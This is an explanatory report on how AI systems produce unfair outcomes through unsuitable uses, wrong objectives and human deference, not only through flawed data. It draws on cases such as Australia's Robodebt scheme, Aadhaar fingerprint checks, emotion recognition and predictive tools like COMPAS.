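# Sources of AI bias beyond the training data: unsuitable uses, wrong objectives and human deference

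## What does bias mean here, and why is training data not the whole explanation?

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic and unjustified difference in a system's outcomes for different groups of people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes racial bias in face recognition, in predictions of who will commit another crime, and in health-care tools that underestimate what some patients need. Flawed training data is the usual explanation and often the correct one, but a system can also treat groups unfairly when its data are accurate, because of what people chose to build and how other people use it.

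### How a system comes to decide about people

Suppose a bank wants software to help with loan applications. Someone at the bank picks the task, which is to spot applicants who will not repay. That is too vague for a computer, so the developers choose a *target*, the quantity the model will predict, such as whether a borrower misses three payments within two years. Missed payments are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, which here is whether the loan is a good idea. The developers then gather *training data*, the recorded examples from which a model learns. Each example describes a past borrower and has a label that records whether the payments came in.

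The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program adjusts these numbers until the formula's predictions fit the recorded results as closely as possible. Someone has to define what counts as a close fit, and that definition is part of the *objective*, which is what a system is built to maximise or minimise, including its target and how errors count. If the developers decide that missing one defaulter is as bad as refusing ten good customers, they will get a different model from the same records than if they had counted the two errors equally.

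The finished model gives each applicant a probability of default. To turn that into a decision, the bank sets a *threshold*, the score at which a prediction becomes an action, and refuses everyone above, say, 20 percent. An applicant who scores above the threshold but would have repaid is a *false positive*, a case the system wrongly flagged. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent catches more defaulters but also turns away more people who would have repaid. Finally, a loan officer sees the flag and may or may not act on it.

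The MIT computer scientists Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe much the same sequence, from data collection to deployment, in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. They stress that every stage involves choices about which people can reasonably disagree. In predictive policing, for example, the police may care most about not missing anyone dangerous, while the neighbourhood may care most about false positives.

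### Disparity, bias and the statistician's bias

A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups in an outcome or an error rate. Suppose an employer's screening software passes 60 percent of men and 42 percent of women. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, quotes a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines: enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate here is seven tenths of the men's, which is below that threshold.

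Evidence of that kind doesn't show whether a disparity is justified. A model that predicts a disease more often in a population where the disease is more common may be right. The *International AI Safety Report* states that there is no settled way to separate data that reflect legitimate differences, such as disease prevalence, from data that perpetuate bias. Calling a disparity "bias" therefore always involves a judgement about what would have been fair, which no measurement can provide.

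"Bias" also has technical senses, which cause much confusion. Schwartz and colleagues cite an international standard that defines it as "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". A bathroom scale that reads one kilogram too heavy for everybody is biased in this statistical sense but treats no group worse than another. Machine-learning researchers also speak of *inductive bias*, which the survey *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) explains as the assumptions a particular model makes. No model can learn without some. One article, *Five views on the foundations of data science*, even suggests that "bias" has become the most useless word in the field.

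### What flawed data do explain

If a group is scarce in the training data, a model has little to learn from and tends to do worse on that group. One example is ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45 percent of the pictures came from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India, and that a classifier trained on them did worse at recognising subjects such as a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. More varied data can help in such cases. After researchers showed that commercial face-analysis software did badly on darker-skinned women, companies sought more varied faces, and Prospect magazine reported that models with better data give better results on darker faces.

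Suresh and Guttag use an invented story to show that collecting more data doesn't always fix bias. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, based on ratings people gave earlier candidates. It rates women lower, so he also collects many more records of women. His model doesn't improve, because it was learning to predict the raters' opinions and the new records contained more of the same opinions.

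Their formal version of this is worth following, because it shows which fix can reach which fault. Let *X* and *Y* be the ideal facts and results one would like to have for a whole population. A sampling function *s* picks the people who end up in the dataset. Two further functions, *r* and *t*, turn the ideal *X* and *Y* into the facts and labels that the dataset actually holds. Training on these produces a model *f̂*. The real-world decision is then

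*d* = *h*(*f̂*(*x̂*), *z*),

where *x̂* is the recorded information about a new person, *z* is whatever the decision-maker knows from elsewhere, and *h* is the way that person or institution turns a prediction into an action. Collecting more examples changes *s*. It does nothing about *t*, which was the colleague's problem, since *t* had replaced ability with somebody's rating of ability. And if the trouble is in *h*, say because a judge reads a risk score as a guide to the length of a sentence, then even a perfect *f̂* would not prevent it.

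### Wider lists of causes

The idea that bias has several origins predates modern machine learning. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three categories. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises them, pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias from technical constraints, and emergent bias from the context of use. Only the first looks much like what is now called "biased data", and even that bias starts in society and reaches the system through the data.

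Suresh and Guttag name six sources of harm:

- *Historical bias*: the data describe the world correctly, and the world is the problem.
- *Representation bias*: some groups are too scarce in the sample.
- *Measurement bias*: the recorded facts or labels are poor proxies, or poorer for one group than another.
- *Aggregation bias*: one model serves groups for whom the same facts mean different things. A blood-sugar measure common in diabetes care, for example, differs in complex ways across ethnicities and genders.
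- *Evaluation bias*: the test data or the chosen measure of success hide a group's errors.
- *Deployment bias*: people use the system for something other than the problem it was meant to solve.

The list has since changed slightly. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) use five types of bias. One of them, algorithmic bias, covers model design choices that produce uneven error rates.

Schwartz and colleagues divide bias differently, into systemic bias (the rules and habits of institutions), statistical and computational bias, and human bias. They argue that efforts to deal with AI bias concentrate on the second category, through representative datasets and fair algorithms, and overlook the other two. They also start the life cycle earlier than most engineers would, at a "pre-design" stage in which somebody assumes that a problem needs AI. Cleaning the data later does not test that assumption.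 They warn against relying on people to catch the software's mistakes, because the biases that affect human decisions are mostly unconscious and awareness alone does not control them.

### The argument of 2020

The disagreement became public in June 2020, after a Twitter user gave a pixelated picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a Duke University model that generates a sharp face to match a blurred one, and it produced a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the network had been trained on mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias" (quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias*, 2020).

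LeCun had a good case about PULSE itself. Its developers also blamed racially imbalanced data, and *Image Resolution in Black and White* describes a system whose accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 percent after training on a more diverse set. LeCun did not claim that data are the only cause, and listed five in posts collected by the online magazine The Gradient: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the deployment. LeCun's narrower claim was that data are the primary source of bias in modern networks, because these networks learn their own features from raw input, whereas older systems relied on features that engineers designed by hand.

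Several researchers disputed even that. LeCun's preferred fix was to equalise how often each category appears during training, and one pointed out in reply that this is itself a choice about the algorithm. El Mahdi El Mhamdi objected on mathematical grounds that, with the whole American population as training data, a model that minimises squared error would make almost everyone look white, while one that minimises absolute error might make more people look Black. The example seems to have the two effects reversed. Suppose three quarters of a population have a skin brightness of 0.8 and one quarter 0.2, and a model must give a single guess for everybody. Squared error is smallest at the average, 0.65, while absolute error is smallest at the median, 0.8, which ignores the minority completely. The general point still holds, since the output changes with the error measure even though the data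 stay the same.

Gebru's objection went beyond loss functions. In a conference talk that year, she said that many people now understood the need for more diverse datasets, but that their understanding stopped short of "social and structural problems". Retraining PULSE could not have shown whether she was right, because her claim was about which questions people ask. The exchange ended with LeCun apologising for how his comments had come across and then leaving Twitter.

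Sara Hooker (2021) argues the technical half of the objection in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*. As *Bias in the Machine?* restates her argument, developers can repair the data only if they know in advance which sensitive attributes are connected with the harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. They rarely have both. But they control other things that can affect accuracy for groups that are scarce in the data. A summary of Hooker's essay by the research group FinRegLab mentions the length of training and the use of differential privacy (a technique that adds noise so that nobody can recover an individual's record). Compressing a finished model to save memory can also have this effect. These examples show that two models with the same training data can differ in how badly they treat those groups, which is enough to refute the idea that a model merely reflects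 its dataset. They don't show that design produces bias independently of the data, because the groups that suffer were already thinly represented in it.

### What the international reports list

The AI safety reports that governments have sponsored since 2024 acknowledge these sources of bias unevenly. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) named skewed data, choices during development and the premature deployment of flawed systems. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentions design choices such as content filters, but its table of nine bias sources is mostly about data, such as who is in the sample, who labelled it and which features the developers left out. The table has no row for wrong objectives or for people trusting the output too much. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al.) narrowed its scope to risks at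 the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer treats bias as a topic, although it discusses over-reliance on AI and training objectives that capture only part of what developers intend.

### Where the data end

Three causes besides the training data matter most. An organisation may use a system for a task that automation does badly, or for a decision that should not rest on a prediction. Developers may build the system to optimise the wrong thing, as when a health-care model predicts patients' costs instead of how ill they are. People may also accept the system's output without checking it, which is known as automation bias.

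The second cause could also be classed as a data problem, because choosing a target means choosing a column of the dataset. In this report, a cause lies beyond the data if a complete and accurate record of the world would not have removed the fault. To apply the test, keep the target, the objective, the threshold and the users as they are, and imagine that the records of those same quantities were perfect. The smile detector would then work, so its fault was in the data. The hiring model would still rate women lower even if it had every rating that anybody ever gave, correctly transcribed, so its fault lies beyond the data.

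By this distinction, historical bias is a problem beyond the training data, although the 2025 report classifies it under data curation. In 2018, women led 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5 percent women would match that figure exactly, but whether it should depends on the system's purpose.

Arrests are harder to classify. Developers often use them as a proxy for crime, but where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests. One can describe this as bad data on crime or as sound data on the wrong target, and the software would be identical either way. The test goes by what the model predicts, which is arrests, so this counts as a wrong target. The practical reason for classifying it this way is that cleaning up the arrest records would not help.

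The two kinds of cause mix when a group is small. Suresh and Guttag note that even a perfectly representative sample can serve a minority badly. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population, it makes up 5 percent of the examples, and the model will probably be less reliable for it. More records of that group would help, but so might an objective that gave more weight to errors on that group, without any new records.

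## When is an AI system the wrong tool for a task?

An AI system is the wrong tool when no version of it could do the task, or when the task does not call for software. A program that claims to detect dishonesty will still give every face a score, whether or not faces reveal dishonesty, and if an employer or border guard acts on the scores, the errors will hurt people. Purely random errors would make the tool useless but not biased. In practice, the errors are not random, because they depend on what the system picked up from its inputs and on whom people choose to run it on.

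### A catalogue of AI that does not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that debates about ethical AI tend to skip the earlier question of whether the product works. They selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 from a crowdsourced database of more than 800 AI controversies. In each case, a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm, and they sorted the cases by what had gone wrong.

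| Group | Type of failure | A case from Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Software that infers "criminality" from a face |
| | Practically impossible | Predicting crime without accurate records of crime |
| Engineering failures | Design | Voice checks for exam cheats that did little to protect the innocent |
| | Implementation | An Idaho disability-benefit formula whose makers had to discard two thirds of their records |
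| | Missing safety features | A smoke alarm that an accidental wave of the hand could switch off |
| Failures after deployment | Robustness | A search engine that presented what *not* to do in a seizure as advice |
| | Adversarial attack | Printed masks that fool face recognition |
| | Unanticipated use | Las Vegas police running unsuitable photos in almost half their face searches |
| Communication failures | Overstated capabilities | An "AI" bookkeeping service in which human accountants did most of the work |
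| | Misrepresented capabilities | Face recognition that Amazon marketed to police with a lower confidence threshold than it later said they should use |

Most of these are fixable in principle, but a better model, a larger dataset or a more careful engineer would not help with the impossible tasks.

A task is *conceptually impossible* if nothing observable has a plausible connection with what the system is supposed to predict. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on predicting criminality from a person's appearance, supposedly "with no racial bias". The Coalition for Critical Technology replied that the only plausible link between a face and criminality is the biased way society labels people as criminals. Suppose a developer trains a model on photographs of convicted people and of everyone else. The model will tend to use any feature that separates the two sets.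 If courts convict one ethnic group more often for the same conduct, that group's features will help to separate them, and so will the lighting in police stations if the convicted people were photographed there. The model may then be accurate on new photographs from the same two sources and consistently biased against that group, although it has learned nothing about conduct.

A task is *practically impossible* if its target is real but nobody can record it well enough. Raji and colleagues put many predictive policing tools in this category. Crime has a fairly fixed definition, but arrests are a poor proxy for it, and victims report only some crimes. They conclude that the accurate data the task needs "does not and will never exist". That seems too strong as a claim about every offence. Owners who want an insurance payment have a reason to report a stolen car, so records of car theft are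 probably better than most. A task can also be impossible for one developer and feasible for another. Raji and colleagues blame the fragmented, billing-centred American health system for several failures of medical AI, including an IBM cancer tool that used synthetic patients and gave unsafe recommendations.

They concede that arguments from impossibility sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds, which makes these arguments hard to use in practice. In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) names the category "Impossible AI" but declines to settle which systems belong in it.

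### The solutionism trap

A task may not need software even if software can do it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe five traps for people who try to build fair machine learning, including the *solutionism trap*, the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. They trace this trap to the way researchers in the field begin with a model and then widen their view to include the data, the users and the institution. Each step may improve the model, but none prompts them to ask whether anyone should build it.

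They name two situations in which starting from technology is likely to fail. In the first, people disagree about what would be fair, or their views are changing, but code commits to a single answer. In the second, an adequate model would need more information than anyone can collect or process. Their example is software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. They ask whether "failure to appear" is partly a proxy for poverty. If defendants miss hearings because they can't pay for the journey, a court might achieve more by paying bus fares than by using a score, but a team hired to improve the score has no reason to find that out.

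The idea has grown into a wider call to refuse some technologies. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) reports that scholars in the humanities question whether some should exist at all. Selbst and colleagues more cautiously recommend studying a tool's possible effects before introducing it when the stakes are high and the evidence is thin. They reserve "heavy resistance" for systems that depend on things nobody can measure.

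### Robodebt: a sum that could not give the answer

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government accused hundreds of thousands of people of receiving too much in benefits. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used a fixed rule and had no training data, so biased training data cannot explain what it did.

Australian law sets benefits by what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held figures that employers had reported for a year or some other long period. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system divided a recipient's income for the year evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the average was higher, the system invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income. If they didn't, the benefits agency demanded money back.

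Suppose a worker earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. The system divides the year's total of A$19,500 by 26 and assigns A$750 of income to every fortnight, including those in which the worker earned nothing. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) With an income of A$750, the benefit would be A$175, so the worker appears to have been overpaid A$325 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The false debt is A$4,225, and the scheme could add a 10 percent penalty. A second worker who earns A$750 every fortnight has the same yearly total, but the average is correct and no debt appears.

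The tax figure is accurate to the dollar in both cases, but it can't be used to work out income in each fortnight, because 26 unknown amounts can add up to A$19,500 in infinitely many ways. Averaging is statistically unbiased over the whole year, since the overestimates and underestimates cancel. But people claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn little, and averaging overstates their income in those fortnights.

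So the rule worked against people with irregular earnings, who included nearly all benefit recipients who worked. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government records for the public inquiry into the scheme, wrote on the website Austaxpolicy that fewer than 3 percent of people with earnings on youth payments had a stable income over the year. The figure for parenting payments was 5 to 10 percent. Students fared badly because the Australian tax year starts in July and the academic year around January. Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for half a tax year and then studied for the other half. Whiteford also notes that governments had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take casual and part-time work.

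Averaging was in limited use before Robodebt. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a mismatch between tax and benefit records used to prompt an official to look at the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officials did this for about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Robodebt set out to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, mostly without staff. Comparing records was a reasonable way to decide which files to check, but it became the wrong tool when the agency treated the result as proof.

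The burden of proof then moved to the recipients. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The designers left a telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In pilots, only about 40 percent of people had made contact at all. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online version, or 99,404 recipients, had debts based on averaging.

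Robodebt is an imperfect example of the solutionism trap, because government lawyers did question the method. They warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared that proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Including "should we automate this?" in a checklist is little help if officials conceal the answer. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than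 A$2.4 billion.

### Fingerprints at the ration shop

India sells subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops. Many of these shops check customers' identity with a fingerprint reader linked to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, partly to stop shopkeepers from recording false sales and selling the grain elsewhere. The reader compares a customer's fingerprint with a template recorded at enrolment and accepts the customer if the similarity score passes a threshold. Years of farm work or bricklaying wear down the ridges of the skin, which lowers the score and can cause the reader to reject people who have given their true identity.

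A chapter on data quality in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists the exclusion of people by Aadhaar's biometric checks among real-world failures. Data quality is the problem when the enrolment scan was poor, but not when the scan was perfect and a labourer's fingerprint ridges have since worn away. Lowering the threshold for a match would admit more of these labourers, but also more impostors.

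A good overall success rate can hide a high failure rate for one group. Suppose 100 of a shop's 1,000 customers do heavy manual work, and the fingerprint reader wrongly refuses 10 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It works for 98 percent of customers, but 10 of the 19 people it refuses are labourers, who make up only a tenth of customers. The fingerprint check is a bad tool mainly when it is the only way to get food, so the shop could fix much of this without changing the software, for instance by accepting a code sent to a phone or a signed record from a second official.

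### Reading feelings from faces

Emotion recognition software labels a face as angry, happy or afraid. Companies have offered it to employers and schools, and in 2018 the European Union began using a system at its borders that was meant to detect lies from travellers' tiny facial movements. Much of this software relies on Basic Emotion Theory, the idea that each emotion has a characteristic facial expression that is the same for everyone.

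Sharma writes that research has repeatedly contradicted the theory, and cites a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. The review found that people in the same emotional state do not reliably make the same face, that the same expression can accompany different emotions, and that researchers had not accounted well enough for context and culture. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30 percent of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when they are concentrating. Software that detected scowls perfectly would therefore miss most anger and label some people angry when they are only concentrating.

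Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs and found that both tended to assign more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones.

Defenders of the technology see such results as a reason to improve it. Sharma describes researchers who found disparities between age groups and called for more inclusive development. Sharma also describes others who want data that reflect how ambiguous expressions are. NIST has described some emotion AI as "emerging experimental" work. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, proposed a ban only for federal law enforcement, because the research might still lead to something valuable.

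This reply is partly right. A face does carry some information, and a system that also had the person's voice, words and situation might guess their feelings better than chance. But more varied photographs only help the software recognise facial movements or, like the hiring model trained on ratings, predict its labellers' opinions. The dispute is about whether feelings can be inferred from those movements, and a developer who wants to defend that inference needs evidence of what the photographed people felt.

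### What the EU has banned

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The first draft would only have required companies to tell people they were using such software, with some extra privacy protection. Critics said this would legitimise a practice with almost no scientific basis, and Sharma credits campaigners with the change to a ban.

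The preamble gives two reasons for the ban: doubts about the science, expressed in terms close to those of Barrett's review, and the imbalance of power between an employer and a worker or a school and a pupil. The second reason explains why the ban covers workplaces and schools but not border checks. The scientific doubts apply to all three, because if the software can't read emotions in an office, it can't read them at a border either.

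Other prohibitions in Article 5 concern systems that might be objectionable even if they worked:

- Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
- Social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or character, is illegal where it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. The preamble warns of discrimination and exclusion.
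- Predicting that an individual will commit a crime is illegal if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The preamble appeals to the presumption of innocence, under which people answer for what they have done.

The article also restricts manipulative systems, the exploitation of vulnerable people, the indiscriminate scraping of face images and live face recognition by police in public places. Sharma notes that it does not cover predictions of gender identity or of where crime will happen, and that law enforcement has fairly broad exemptions. The result looks like a political compromise, and it can't serve as a list of what works.

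### Chatbots in jobs nobody tested them for

Robodebt's designers knew what it would be used for, but the user of a general-purpose chatbot chooses the task, often long after the developer has finished testing. Selbst and colleagues describe a related mistake, the *portability trap*, which is assuming that a tool made for one social setting will work as well in another. The 2024 interim report on AI safety chaired by Bengio treats "product functionality issues" in general-purpose AI as a separate risk from bias, but the two can overlap.

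In January 2026 Craig Guildford, then chief constable of West Midlands Police in England, told a parliamentary committee that an error in the force's intelligence about supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv came from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. The force had cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The force's assessment went to the local safety group that barred Maccabi's supporters from a match at Aston Villa in November 2025. Guildford had earlier told the committee that the force had not used AI.

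The invented match was one item in a longer case, and the group might well have reached the same decision without it. But the evidence for a decision about a particular group of people included a false statement about them, which came from a tool that nobody had assessed for police intelligence. A more capable model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a police force would still need to know how often it makes them on the force's own questions, which general tests don't measure.

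### Who bears the errors

A system can have the same error rate for every group and still do most of its damage to one. Suppose two groups have 10,000 members each, none of whom has done anything wrong. An agency screens 6,000 people in the first group and 1,000 in the second, and its software wrongly flags 5 percent of those screened in each. That makes 300 false positives in the first group and 50 in the second, a ratio of six to one. Suppose also that a fifth of the people flagged in the first group get the decision overturned, compared with three fifths in the second, who have lawyers, time or a good command of the language. That leaves 240 errors in the first group and 20 in the second, a ratio of twelve to one. An audit that compared only the software's error rates would not have found this disparity.

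Governments tend to screen the people who depend on them. Only people who had claimed benefits could be accused under Robodebt. The voice checks listed among the failures above were run on people who had taken English tests for British visas. As Raji and colleagues recount, journalists had shown in 2014 that some candidates sent others to sit the exam. The testing company then ran voice recognition on 58,459 tests and classed 58 percent as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results, but it began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, though only a fraction of the winners disproved the accusation. It is hard to prove that a voice on an old recording is one's own, especially for someone who may have to leave the country.

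An appeal also needs someone who can overrule the system. When Idaho's formula cut support for people with developmental disabilities, the officials who heard appeals felt, as one summary put it, that it was "beyond my authority and my expertise to question the quality of this result". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear path to review and an explanation in plain language, and that independent experts have access to the rules and algorithms. These measures make errors easier to contest, but the person wronged still has to contest them.

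### Would people do any better?

A flawed AI system may still be better than the person who would otherwise do the task. Selbst and colleagues accept that the judgements of probation officers and judges have great potential for bias, and that this is why people turn to software. It would be unreasonable to reject a tool for errors that officials make more often.

The objection is strong where the tool does part of the job. Before fingerprint readers, an Indian family could lose its grain because a shopkeeper falsified a ledger. A check that stops some of that theft may be worth having even if it refuses some labourers, provided they have another way to identify themselves. Raji and colleagues say that nobody needs to weigh the harms and benefits of a product that doesn't work, but somebody does have to weigh them for the many products that work for some people some of the time.

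Comparing an AI system with a human is a much weaker defence of the system when the task is impossible, because the comparison leaves out the option of not doing the task. A manager who guesses employees' feelings from their faces is missing the same information as software that does so. If both are bad at it, the sensible course may be to ask the employees, or to stop basing decisions on their apparent mood.

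Robodebt had a known human alternative, in which officials checked files and contacted employers. They were slower and would have left some overpayments unrecovered, but they obtained the fortnightly figures that the law required. They could also have noticed after a few files that averaging gave wrong answers for students, whereas by late 2016 the automated system was sending out 20,000 letters a week with the same mistake built in.

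## When is a prediction about a person a poor basis for a decision?

Robodebt applied a fixed rule to people's past income. Many other systems learn from old cases to predict what a person will do next. A court might then use the prediction to decide whether to detain a defendant, or a college might use it to decide whether to offer a student tutoring. People's pasts carry some information about their futures, but it may be too weak to justify the action. Even a good prediction doesn't show that the action will help.

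### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) named this practice *predictive optimisation* in their paper *Against Predictive Optimization*. The term means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A college does this if it uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score does not, because its rule involves no machine learning. A college that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers doesn't either, because the model copies their judgements rather than predicting how applicants will do.

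Predictive models are attractive because each is built for one explicit goal, and anyone with the data can measure how well it does. Officials who write rules by hand, by contrast, rarely test whether the rules work, and human judgement is inconsistent.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, including the top 100 New York Times results for "algorithm", papers from a leading machine-learning conference and contests on the data-science site Kaggle. They found 47 possible examples and picked eight widespread ones that heavily affect people's lives. All eight were still in use and had enough documentation to examine.

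| System | What the model predicts | What someone decides |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Re-arrest within two years, or a missed court date | Whether to release a defendant before trial, or the bail amount |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Success in a job | Whether to hire or interview someone |
| EAB Navigate | Staying enrolled, or graduating | Whether to offer a student help |
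| Upstart | Repayment, or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Whether an assessor would see a high risk of suicide | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Health-care costs | Whether to give a patient extra care |
| Velogica | Death, or a lapsed policy | Whether to sell life insurance, and at what price |

They raise seven objections:

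- *Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.* Two students may be equally likely to leave a college, one because she is failing and the other because she plans to move to another city. Tutoring helps only the first.
- *The target may not match what matters.* Courts care about crime, but their records show arrests.
- *The training data may describe different people.* The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for American courts, used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
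- *Social outcomes are hard to predict.* COMPAS could draw on 137 facts about a defendant, and researchers nearly matched it with two.
- *Technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance between groups.*
- *Proper appeals are expensive.* People need to see their data, understand the decision and reach someone who can correct it, which uses up the savings that developers promise. None of the eight systems seemed to provide this adequately.
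- *People adapt to the system.* A proposed American score for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant. Since younger patients tend to live longer, it gave people with kidney disease a reason not to look after their kidneys.

The objection about unequal performance rests on arithmetic. Suppose a court's tool labels defendants high or low risk, and in every group 60 percent of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20 percent of those labelled low risk. In a group of 1,000 where 400 people reoffend, the tool must label 500 high risk, of whom 200 will not reoffend. In a group of 1,000 where 300 reoffend, it must label 250 high risk, of whom 100 will not. The tool wrongly flags 200 of the 600 people who do not reoffend in the first group (33 percent), but only 100 of the 700 in the second (14 percent). With imperfect predictions, a developer can equalise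 those two rates only by letting "high risk" mean a different chance of reoffending for each group.

That objection is directly about bias. A poor target, unrepresentative data and gaming cause bias when they affect groups unequally. The Allegheny tool, for example, draws on records of public services, which cover poor families more fully than families who pay for private therapy. Weak links between prediction and action, limited accuracy and the lack of a way to appeal would be problems even if there were no groups to compare. They concern *legitimacy*, which is whether an institution is entitled to use this power over people. Wang and colleagues argue that a legitimate system must at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers advertise, since the public accepted it on those terms.

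*Against Predictive Optimization* concludes that predictive optimisation is illegitimate unless the developer shows otherwise. Its main evidence is a grid of eight systems and seven objections, with some support for all 56 combinations. But more than half of the entries, including all seven for Velogica, rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which the paper blames on secretive developers and a lack of research. The objections were also drawn from past controversies, so it is not surprising that they fit controversial systems such as COMPAS. A more serious problem is that several of the objections apply to people too. A judge who sets bail without software is also making a prediction, often from the same records, and may be harder to question.

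Their work produced a rubric of 27 questions, with two to five for each objection. Developers would have to answer them before deployment, and campaigners and journalists could use them to challenge a system. At present, outsiders usually have to prove that a system does harm.

### How predictable are lives?

The best-known test of how accurate such predictions can be is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave researchers data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables per family, drawn from home visits and interviews with parents, teachers and the child, up to the age of nine. Participants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the household had been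 evicted or was in material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or joined a training scheme. They saw these outcomes for half the families, and the organisers kept the rest for scoring. The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams.

The score was

*R*² = 1 − (the model's squared error ÷ the squared error from guessing the average for everyone).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, the typical error is only 11 percent smaller than from guessing the average, because the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams used varied methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to go wrong on the same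 families.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They deliberately included many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and reported 1.75. He went to school online, and that term he had worked in the basement, where he played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. A girl they call Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning.

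They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f̂*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f̂*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²],

where *Y* is the outcome, *X* the recorded facts and *f̂* the model. The first part, *irreducible error*, is how much people with identical records still differ. The second, *learning error*, is how far the model is from the true average for people with those records. A better algorithm reduces only learning error. Recording more facts can reduce irreducible error, and a survey that asked about neighbours might have helped with Lola, but no survey at age nine could have recorded Charles's term in the basement. More facts also make learning harder. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, the possible combinations of answers would far outnumber all the people who have ever lived.

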